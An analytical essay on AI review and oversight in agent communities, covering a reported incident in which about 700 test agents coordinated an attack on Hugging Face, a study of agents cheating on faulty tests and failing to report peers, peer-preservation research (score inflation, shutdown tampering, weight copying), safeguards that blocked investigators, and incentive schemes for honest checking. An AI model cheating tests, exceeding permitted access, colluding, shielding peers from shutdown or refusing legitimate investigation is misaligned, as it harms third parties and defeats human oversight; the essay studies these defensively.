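The weak point of any tiered review system is the decision to send a case to the next tier. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first tier handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. It sends up 60 of those errors, along with 90 cases it got right, and the second tier gets 10% of these 150 cases wrong. That leaves 55 errors: 40 that were never sent up and 15 from the second tier. Even a perfect second tier would leave 40. If the first tier instead sent up 80 of its errors and the same 90 correct cases, the ordinary second tier would leave only 37 errors (20 + 17). Improving the first reviewer can therefore reduce errors more than improving the last.

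In the health system, removing the first tier hurt safety more than removing a higher one, and putting stronger models in the early tiers raised performance by more than 2% over less suitable arrangements. Reviewers often asked for human review even when they were more than 90% confident, mostly because they considered the risk high or critical. This is sensible because a confident reviewer can still be wrong, and mistakes do the most harm in dangerous cases. But a reviewer that confidently underestimates the risk will not escalate the case, and neither will an agent that declines to report a peer.

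### Attempts to keep reviewers independent

The easiest remedy is to have every reviewer record a verdict before any discussion. The community can then count the original verdicts, and a lone warning stays on record even if the reviewer who raised it later withdraws it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) note in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that an early judgment can anchor later ones, and that adding reviewers does not stop one poorly supported review from swaying the decision. They propose that a second person check whether an important criticism has adequate support before it reaches the people who decide. The proposal is untested, and the extra check would slow down urgent reports.

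Telling models to be independent seems to achieve less. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Adding people has worked better, though the evidence is thin. In a separate study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, feedback from clinicians raised the tiered system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. Conversely, Li cites a study by Thakkar and colleagues in which human reviewers benefited from AI feedback on their reviews. But people who read the same AI report may start to share its errors. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* therefore suggests giving the report to only one of two reviewers, so that the other investigates without its influence.

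Reviewers can also receive different information. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) asked eight AI systems to repair damaged records. When each system received its own random version of the damage, all eight failed on 4.59% of the records. When they all received the same version, all eight failed on 6.98%. The average failure rate hardly changed, rising from 59.23% to 59.91%. The experiment was artificial and did not meet the success criteria Zinner had set in advance. If the effect is real, a community that looked only at average accuracy would not notice it.

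So far, AI reviewers have been most clearly independent when they used different tools. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80% of the planted numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%, and the correlation between their detections was only about 0.04. Together they would have found about 98%. Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 27%, and together they would have found about 60%. Both used Claude Opus 4.7 for part of their work, but Skepthical ran a fixed set of checks and read the cited papers, while Claude Code wrote its own programs to test the numbers. Giving two reviewers different ways to test the work may therefore make them more independent than choosing them from different companies.

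## Whether AI agents report one another

The AI reviewers described so far had instructions to look for faults. Most agents in a working community will have other jobs, and an agent that comes across another's misconduct will have to decide for itself whether to tell anyone. Noticing the problem and judging it correctly makes no difference if the agent stays silent. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents at OpenAI faced this choice over several days, and none of them told a human.

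### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a specific vulnerability in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof of success. Some tasks were impossible because the vulnerability did not lead to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. From 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on the test without several of the safeguards in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone.

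On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR estimates that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board and about 700 of them had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

Most of the attackers were trying to find out how the test would score them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a second check would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

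Of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, more than 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several motives. The labelers found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check the labels closely.

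### What agents did when they recognised misconduct

Many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked for such remarks in only 10 to 30 transcripts, but found them often.

A few agents held back. METR describes one that judged another agent's activity malicious and stayed out entirely. A second decided it would be unethical to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to. OpenAI's account is somewhat more favourable: "some agents" walked away, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither account gives a number. Since more than 90% of the 533 agents joined the attack, at most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

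When an agent withdraws from an attack, the attack continues without it. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had tried to alert a human or considered it. It found none that had tried and between three and six that had considered it, which is fewer than one in 200. The search relied on an AI model and may have missed some cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, fewer than 5% of the agents would have considered alerting a human.

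The agents that considered reporting problems gave reasons for staying silent. One that found exposed credentials reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task. Another wondered whether it could notify someone and concluded, "No user." No person was waiting for its messages, but METR found no agent that looked for another way to reach one. Other agents posted their concerns on the message board. One that saw a private key in a log called for urgent containment there, but its warning mainly reached the agents causing the problem.

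### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents built checks on one another, mainly to protect shared work. An agent could claim a file or job, post a hold asking others to wait, or veto a plan. METR classified about 3,800 of the board's messages as coordination.

Sometimes these rules worked well. In one case, a shared file vanished and the agent responsible for it did not respond. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to use it because the team let only one member write there. It looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The agent responsible for the file later thanked it. At other times, agents ignored holds or overwrote work that others had asked them to leave alone. One agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. It went ahead when nobody replied, although agents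 busy with their own work may not have looked at the board in that time.

A veto once protected an outsider. An agent had found login details for an email account and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one obeyed. An agent with the same name as the objector had found working Hugging Face credentials the day before the attack and shared them with everybody, so the objector apparently opposed manipulating a person but not breaking into a company's servers.

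Posts on the board could also remove an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm an uninvolved company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

In both cases an agent accepted the group's decision as if the group had the right to make it. A third agent reasoned that it was free to try some credentials because there was no hold on the board against it. When METR asked for a second look at a deceptive change, the analysis agent played it down partly because the change had been approved on the board. Asking other participants for permission is a useful check only if some of them would refuse for the right reasons, and here nearly everyone available to ask wanted the same thing.

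On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it did not intend. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could verify which messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys for verifying signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying it. Signatures would help a community identify which agent made an accusation, but they would not prevent an agent from signing an order to attack.

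### Who raised the alarm

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and published an account on 16 July, without yet knowing whose agents they were. By then, OpenAI had received several warnings of its own, including an alert reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

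| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What it noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool at OpenAI | Suspicious signs | Axios lists it among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on |
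| 4–5 July | OpenAI's security team | An outage caused by heavy agent activity | The team closed one security hole and rebuilt the system, which erased the board, and testing resumed |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | The intrusion | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to the attack the next day |

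The record also includes a human failure to report. The team that saw the board in May noticed what mattered six weeks before the attack, but the people deciding in July whether to restart the tests did not understand its importance.

The AI that caught the attack belonged to the victim and was assigned to look for intruders. OpenAI had a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and might have caught the attack earlier, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident.

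When Hugging Face tried to investigate, commercial AI models blocked its requests because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A community that wants AI agents to report attacks therefore has to make sure the AI receiving the reports will not block them.

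### A community of near-copies

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI model. This makes their silence less informative than the numbers suggest. Suppose 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human. The chance that all of them would stay silent is

0.99^700 ≈ 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand. But near-copies in similar situations do not decide independently. The 700 silences are closer to one decision repeated 700 times, and a different model might have decided otherwise nearly every time.

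The agents also had the same goal of getting a passing score on a task they could not do. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but most of those that found the board had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board gathered the agents with the strongest motive to break the rules. Many also seemed inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others, and when one hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which may explain part of this willingness to help.

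Nobody had asked the agents to police one another or given them a way to contact a person. OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how a mixed community with a reporting channel would behave, though it is good evidence that recognising serious misconduct is not enough to make capable agents report it.

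OpenAI's response deals mainly with preventing agents from joining attacks. The company is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from persuasive peers, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. An agent could meet both aims and still not report an attack it had refused to join.

### A peer that admits cheating

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that tested a milder version of the same situation with seven models and gave agents a way to report. Each of the 420 teams had three agents running on the same model and a fourth teammate whose messages the researchers had written. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. In one task, the program had to identify leap years under the usual rule, but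 the fifth test required it to treat 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for instance by writing in the expected answer for that one case.

The instructions told each agent that this was its fourth attempt, that the team lead had criticised the earlier ones, and that it must not discuss its task with the others. After every agent had run its tests once, the scripted teammate either said in the team chat that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained this in its report, or stayed silent. Half the teams also learned that a human auditor would review the chat.

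In the teams whose peer admitted cheating, two judge models read each agent's final report to see whether it told the user about the peer, and a human settled their disagreements. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the peer's cheating in 90.0% of its reports when no auditor was promised and 96.7% when one was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it in 86.7% either way. The other five models did so in 0% to 20% of their reports, about 18 of 300 in total. Across all models, the rate was 29.0% without the promise of an auditor and 31.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

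The table shows how often agents cheated themselves, and how many opened the chat to read the peer's message when there was one.

| Model | Cheated, peer silent | Cheated, peer honest | Cheated, peer admitted cheating | Read the peer's message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 98% |
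| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 85% |

GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work as soon as its tests passed and never opened the chat, so it did not know about the peer and could not report it. DeepSeek, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen usually read the message and said nothing about it. These four also cheated most of the time, and an agent that has just cheated has an obvious reason not to draw attention to a peer that did the same. The models that reported were the ones that had followed the rules. With only two such models, both made by Anthropic, we can't tell whether honesty about one's own work leads to reporting or Anthropic's training produces both.

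The comparison with the Hugging Face incident suggests that the reporting channel matters too. Every agent in the experiment had to write a final report to a user, so it could mention the peer by adding a sentence. An agent on OpenAI's message board would have had to find a person first. But having a channel was not enough, because all seven models had one and five rarely used it to mention the peer.

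Very few agents confronted the peer directly. Those 420 agents posted only 11 messages in the chat. In two of them, Claude Opus agents urged the peer to tell its user what it had done, and in another, a DeepSeek agent said it had cheated too. Nearly all the disapproval went into the private reports, so a community that monitored only the chat would have missed it.

#### How much a peer's example matters

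A peer that admitted cheating raised the overall cheating rate from 62.9% to 66.2%, and a peer that openly followed the rules lowered it to 55.7%. These changes are small because several models always or never cheated. DeepSeek, which was often still undecided when the peer's message arrived, cheated in 98% of cases after the first kind of message and 45% after the second. An agent that openly follows the rules may therefore prevent some misconduct without reporting anybody.

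Some agents also used the peer's bad example as an excuse. When the peer had admitted cheating, 13.7% of the agents that cheated called it normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Several referred to a "team norm", usually with only a single message as evidence. This resembles the case of the OpenAI agent that continued because its peers were doing the same thing, although that agent's peers really were doing it.

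Ozer and colleagues also ran 60 teams that combined models from three companies. Agents in these teams cheated 60.0% of the time with a silent peer, 71.7% after the bad example and 65.0% after the good one. So the bad example seemed to spread in mixed teams too, while the good one did not help. The groups were small and chance determined which models were in each team, so this evidence is tentative, but it gives some reason to doubt that combining models from different companies is enough to stop bad conduct from spreading.

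Surprisingly, agents that expected an auditor were about twice as likely to break the rule against discussing their task in the chat (6.3% against 3.2%). Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and 12 were addressed to the team lead. Perhaps some agents used the chat to reach the human they knew was reading it. If so, a community might get more reports by telling agents which channels people read, although expecting an auditor barely changed how often agents reported the peer.

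#### False accusations

The peer in this experiment confessed to cheating, so the reporting rates measure how willing agents are to report misconduct they already know about. An agent that has to work out from a log whether another agent cheated will do worse. The researchers also looked for accusations only in teams where the peer had admitted cheating, so the experiment does not measure how often agents make false accusations.

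That rate could determine whether the reports are useful. If one agent in 20 cheats and peers wrongly accuse 5% of the others, about half of all accusations will be false, even if peers report nearly every cheat. An accusation can also name the wrong agent, as the accidental impersonation on OpenAI's message board shows. A dishonest agent could impersonate another on purpose.

A community could measure how often its agents miss cheating and how often they report innocent peers before it relied on them. It would give them some peers that cheat and some that only look odd, for example by fixing a faulty test with permission, and count the reports about each. Ozer and colleagues paid $51.08 in model fees for their main run and $26.23 for the judging, so a volunteer project could afford a similar experiment.

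### Protecting a peer from shutdown

Agents in that experiment had no reason to think that a report would seriously harm the peer. Other researchers have studied whether agents protect a peer they are checking when it faces shutdown, a tendency they call peer preservation. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that inflated a peer's score, tampered with the mechanism meant to shut it down, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. The models often did so without being given an incentive.

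The LessWrong post *peer preservation in llms a replication and deep dive* reports tests of this behaviour in eight leading models and six scenarios, in which a critic agent deals with a peer. Another model extracted the critic's final scores from the transcripts, and the researchers used the critic's tool calls to identify actions such as copying weights. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, refused the task outright. They considered it unethical to shut the peer down, or at times treated it as a sentient being.

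An inflated score does more damage to a community than a refusal because it looks like an ordinary good review. When a reviewer refuses, everyone can see it, and somebody can give the work to another reviewer. If several reviewers run on models with the same tendency to inflate scores, their agreement will make the inflated score look more reliable. A community could detect this by having a reviewer score the same faulty work twice, once with a shutdown at stake and once without, and comparing the scores.

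These findings also limit what we can conclude from the Claude models' high reporting rates. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are newer than the models that refused, and they told a user about a shortcut in a small programming task. They might report less often if they expected the peer to be shut down as a result. A community could try to avoid this by not telling reviewers what their reviews will lead to, but agents that read its public rules may know anyway.

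### Norm enforcement on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets people operate their own agents. Moltbook is closer to an open community than OpenAI's test was, because its agents have different owners and no common task.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined posts that tell other agents to do something, which were common. Potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm, such as warnings against following them. No central moderator had organised these replies. The paper presents this pattern as an early sign that groups of agents can regulate themselves.

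The study covered only posts and replies, not what agents did afterwards, so it can't show whether agents that saw a warning were less likely to follow the instruction. On OpenAI's message board, agents voiced ethical objections and then usually carried on anyway. By contrast, Ozer and colleagues found that the Claude models said almost nothing in the chat but reported the peer elsewhere. Agents' public messages to one another are therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

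It is also unclear whose norms the agents were enforcing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, although some owners leave the agent more freedom than others. An agent that warns against a risky instruction may do so because its owner told it to be cautious. People also got around the site's checks for human users and ran spam campaigns there, so some of the posts did not come from independent agents. This human influence is partly useful to a community that wants warnings, since owners can ask their agents to give them, but it weakens the claim that the norms arose among the agents themselves.

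### Giving agents the job of reporting

If agents rarely report one another unprompted, a community can make reporting part of their work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes two kinds of whistleblower agent to uncover collusion, in which agents secretly work together to undermine a check or a market. A peer agent does ordinary work alongside the others and earns a reward for reporting violations that an overseer confirms. A shadow agent only watches messages, prices or shared memory for hidden coordination.

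The shadow agent avoids the main problem on OpenAI's message board, which was that every potential reporter stood to gain from the cheating. It would still need to run on a model that does not protect its peers, and it can report only what it is allowed to see. OpenAI did not know how important the board was, so it probably would not have placed a shadow agent there. A peer agent would have come across the board during its work, as some 1,200 others did, but it would also have had the same incentive to join in.

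According to the proposal, such agents need not be accurate every time, because a higher risk of being reported may deter agents from colluding. Ozer and colleagues found slight support for this. In all three groups, agents cheated somewhat less when they knew an auditor was reading the chat. When the peer had admitted cheating, for example, the rate was 62.4%, compared with 70.0% for agents not aware of an auditor. But the auditor reviewed the chat, not the code, and the researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test.

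*Whistleblowing and the machine*, a position paper presented at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, argues that AI agents should be able to break a duty of confidentiality when the public interest requires it, and perhaps should have to. An agent allowed to do this could have warned Hugging Face during the attack, even if its instructions forbade outside contact.

An agent that reports a peer to outsiders could also do harm by acting on a mistake. If it tells its own user, a person can decide what happens next, but information sent to the police or the press can't be taken back. The false tip in Philadelphia shows that agents sometimes send outsiders invented information even when they don't intend to report wrongdoing. Until someone has measured how often agents accuse innocent peers, it would be safer for a community to let them report to one of its own people, who can check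 the evidence before anyone else hears the accusation. That person must not depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the accused agent, or the report may go no further than the one an OpenAI team could have made in May.

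## Rewarding honest checking and keeping out fake participants

A volunteer who spends an evening reading an agent's log does work that mostly benefits other people. Suppose a thorough check takes $50 worth of effort and spares each of a community's 100 members $2 in harm. The check is worth $200 to the community, but the member who does it gets only $2, so she has a reason to wait for someone else. The companies that relied on OpenSSL without paying for a review were in this position. Some people check anyway, out of curiosity or concern, but a community that needs many hours of dull reading can't count on them.

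Paying checkers is not enough, because a paid checker can approve everything without reading it. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, give the example of a worker hired to find objectionable images who declares every image clean. A community that rewards checking has to distinguish real work from pretence and stop one party from collecting rewards or votes under many names.

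### When spot checks deter cheating

Examining a small share of the work can be enough if the penalties are high. A violation does not pay, on average, if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose an agent's owner saves $20 each time the agent skips a required safety test. The community checks 5% of tasks, and a checker notices a skipped test 80% of the time. The chance of detection is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, so the penalty has to exceed $20 / 0.04 = $500 to make skipping unprofitable. Subtler violations need larger penalties because they are harder to detect. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, assumes that a checker notices subtle manipulation of a result between 33% and 67% of the time. The penalty would have to exceed about $1,200 at the lower rate and about $600 at the higher one.

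Harsh penalties can't fully make up for examining very few tasks, because an owner can't lose more than she has, and the penalties also fall on honest people. Suppose examiners check 5% of tasks and wrongly find a violation in 2% of the honest ones they check. A $1,200 penalty then costs an honest owner an average of $1.20 per task. If she earns $1 per task, she will leave. *AME* (2026), which models a market for contributions to generative AI, finds that when audits cover less than 5% of the work, even very large deposits do not make the market 99% safe.

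The same arithmetic applies to the checkers. Suppose reading a log takes $5 worth of effort, and the community plants a known fault in 10% of logs. A careful reader who finds 80% of the planted faults misses one in 2% of logs, while someone who approves everything unread misses one in 10%. Skipping the work adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a miss, so the fine for a miss must exceed $5 / 0.08 = $62.50 to make reading worthwhile. At that level, the careful reader still pays an average of about $1.25 per log in fines, which her wage has to cover. The community must also fine false alarms, or a checker could pass every test by flagging every log.

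### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the answer

Spot checks require somebody to know the right answer in at least some cases. Peer prediction avoids this requirement by paying a reviewer according to how her report relates to other reviewers' reports. The original method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, pays a reviewer more the better her report predicts what a randomly chosen peer will report (summarised in *Theorist Toolbox*, 2026).

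Suppose 20% of logs contain a fault, and two reviewers each judge a log correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Before anyone reads a log, there is a 26% chance that the second reviewer will call it faulty (18% from real faults and 8% from false alarms). If the first reviewer finds a fault, that chance rises to 65%. Her honest report therefore makes his easier to predict, and a false one makes it harder. One scoring rule divides the probability of his actual report given hers by its probability without hers, and awards her the natural logarithm of the result. When she has found a fault, she gains an average of 0.34 points if she reports it and loses an average of 0.44 if she says there is none.

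Working out those probabilities requires knowing how common faults are and how good the reviewers are. Paying each reviewer $1 whenever the two agree would be simpler, but two reviewers who call every log fine without reading it would then earn $1 per log. Careful reviewers would earn only $0.82 per log on average, because they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the agreement expected by chance. The community uses how often each reviewer says "faulty" and "fine" on other logs to calculate how often the two would agree if they were reviewing unrelated logs. For the careful pair, this is 0.26 × 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.62.

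| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same log | Agreement on unrelated logs | Reward after subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read carefully | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Call every log fine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Flag a quarter of logs at random | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Flag the longest half of the logs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Guessing or always giving the same verdict now earns nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a version for more than two verdicts, such as harmless, minor and serious. In this version, no strategy earns more in equilibrium than telling the truth, and telling the truth always earns more than reporting without checking.

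The last row of the table shows the scheme's weakness. Two reviewers who flag the longest logs agree perfectly while still varying their verdicts, so they earn more than twice as much as the careful pair for almost no work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is unavoidable when a scheme uses only the reviewers' reports and doesn't know beforehand how honest reports would be distributed. If reviewers can all easily see some feature, such as an essay's length or its grammatical mistakes, no such scheme can guarantee that honest reporting earns the most. Human reviewers would somehow have to settle on the same feature, but copies of one AI model may do so without any agreement, because they tend to pick out the same features.

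Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method. A trusted person also evaluates some items, chosen at random, and the reviewer's pay for those items depends on matching that evaluation. For the rest, she gets a flat payment. This gives her a reason to work honestly regardless of what the other reviewers do. The method needs fewer trusted evaluations than combining them with any of the suitable peer-prediction schemes the researchers knew of. They had already used such a system for three years in a large class, where students graded one another and teaching assistants checked some of the grades.

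Dasgupta and Ghosh, however, considered random checking very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate a crowd. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) offers a way to compare the two approaches by working out what share of the work a community would have to spot-check to match a given peer-prediction scheme. A community with some expert time has good reason to use it for spot checks first, because peer prediction can reward participants for agreeing on an easily noticed feature instead of checking the work carefully.

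### Tests with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the logarithmic rule to AI models. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after reading another participant's answer. The other participant earns points if its answer made the first answer easier to predict, so nobody needs to know the right answer to assign the points.

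The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In a separate test, direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers think this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on the participants' answers, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

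This is encouraging for a community of people and small models that has to check much stronger agents. But the method is much less reliable when many participants deceive. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. The method held up better with a smaller expert. Results also varied by subject. Scores followed accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the less accurate models tended to score higher (−0.56).

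In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask the overseeing model whether two responses came from the same source, such as two summaries of one document, rather than which response is better. The score is the share of real pairs the overseer recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus 1. An overseer that recognises 80% of the real pairs and 90% of the mismatched ones gives a score of 0.7, and guessing gives 0. The researchers also manipulated responses to mislead the overseer and tested how well each method separated faithful responses from problematic ones. On this separate measure, where guessing gives 0.5, their method scored 0.70 to 0.77, and models that judged quality scored 0.54 to 0.67. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that participants could still cheat by adding the same useless material to their responses, a variant of the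 trick of flagging long logs.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, let three small models adjust their verdicts to earn peer-prediction rewards. The majority's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge rose to 71%, compared with 60% for the best alternative method. On very hard science questions it reached 23%, compared with 18% for the best alternative, but both were below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The theory behind the method assumes that the models' mistakes are independent because each model runs separately, but Kohli's nine judges also ran separately and were only about as informative as two independent judges.

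All three experiments rewarded answers or summaries. None of them tested whether such rewards would make an agent report another agent's misconduct.

### Reputation scores and deposits

A reputation score makes future work depend on past conduct, so a participant who cheats risks losing later jobs. But an agent could build a good score by doing 50 honest jobs worth $10 each, then use it to steal $5,000. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose, so an agent that relies on the score to decide whether to pay may put any amount at risk. If registration is cheap, an owner can also abandon a name with a bad reputation and register a new one.

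Deposits are harder to abandon because a participant hands over money before starting work and loses some or all of it if the community finds misconduct. The remaining deposit has to stay large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a participant gains $40 from a violation, the chance of detection is 10%, and the penalty is half of whatever remains of a $1,000 deposit. At first the expected loss is $50, which is more than the gain. After one detected violation only $500 remains, so the expected loss falls to $25 and cheating becomes profitable. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes raising the penalty rate for participants with a suspicious history. Each clean audit would then reduce the suspicion, but unexamined work would not.

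Deciding who deserves to lose a deposit is harder than setting its size. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which a randomly chosen committee reruns a disputed computation and compares the results byte for byte. If at least two-thirds of the committee find a mismatch, the operator loses money, part of which goes to the challengers and the committee. This works for computations that always give the same result, but an agent that browsed live websites can't repeat its task under the same conditions.

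In *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised auditing, a human auditor's vote counts as correct if it agrees with the consensus. An auditor who disagrees loses reputation and may lose part of her deposit, especially if her reputation is already low. This might discourage careless votes, but it also punishes an auditor for finding something that the others overlooked. In Liu and colleagues' conference data, only one reviewer raised the issue 81% of the time. Under a consensus rule, most of those reviewers would have done better not to raise it.

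#### What happened in a working registry

ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, is a standard for public registries of AI agents. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. One registry lists agents, a second records ratings of them, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of their work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations, but the share with a valid file listing a service was only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain. They found no working version of the registry for independent checks.

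The ratings were almost useless as a guide to trust. At least 98.7% of them on each blockchain came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The contract that stores the ratings stops an owner from rating her own agent, but she can do so from a new account. It also accepts enormous numbers, and its built-in summary is a plain average. To move an average from *m* to *t* after *n* ratings, an attacker needs one rating of

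(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would not have prevented manipulation for most agents, since the typical agent needed only one extra rating of 100 to pass a threshold of 90. Submitting a rating cost between $0.0027 and $0.055.

Xiong and colleagues then traced where each reviewer's account got its first money. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers shared a source with others in a way that suggested coordination. This doesn't prove they were coordinating, because unrelated people may use the same service to fund their accounts, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels. Removing the suspect ratings left no ratings for 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87%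 on Base.

According to the standard, a plain average is easy to manipulate, and others are expected to build better scores from the raw ratings. Little money has depended on the ratings so far. The typical agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace, and they did not establish that anyone lost money through a false rating. But even that amount is 259 times the cost of changing a score there. The researchers' proposed fixes include using the median, requiring proof of a real transaction, limiting how much each source of funding can influence a score, and making influence cost more as the value at stake rises.

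### A market designed for safety

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues combine identity, reputation, deposits and audits in one proposal. They think very general AI abilities may first emerge from many specialised agents working together, though a single system might develop them first. They want such agents to trade inside a controlled market with guarded connections to the outside world.

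Each agent would have a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner, and so would any agent it created. A tamper-proof log would record each agent's transactions and decisions. Before accepting a high-stakes task, an agent would place a deposit with a neutral holder. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. The market could also freeze the deposit of an agent that broke trust and revoke its credentials. Human overseers from several independent bodies would investigate incidents, while software monitored for signs of collusion, such as circular payments or supposedly independent agents fixing prices.

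Careful agents need more computing and time, so careless ones can undercut them. To counter this incentive to be careless, Tomašev and colleagues also suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, and fees on agents that burden others, for instance by filling a shared database with duplicates.

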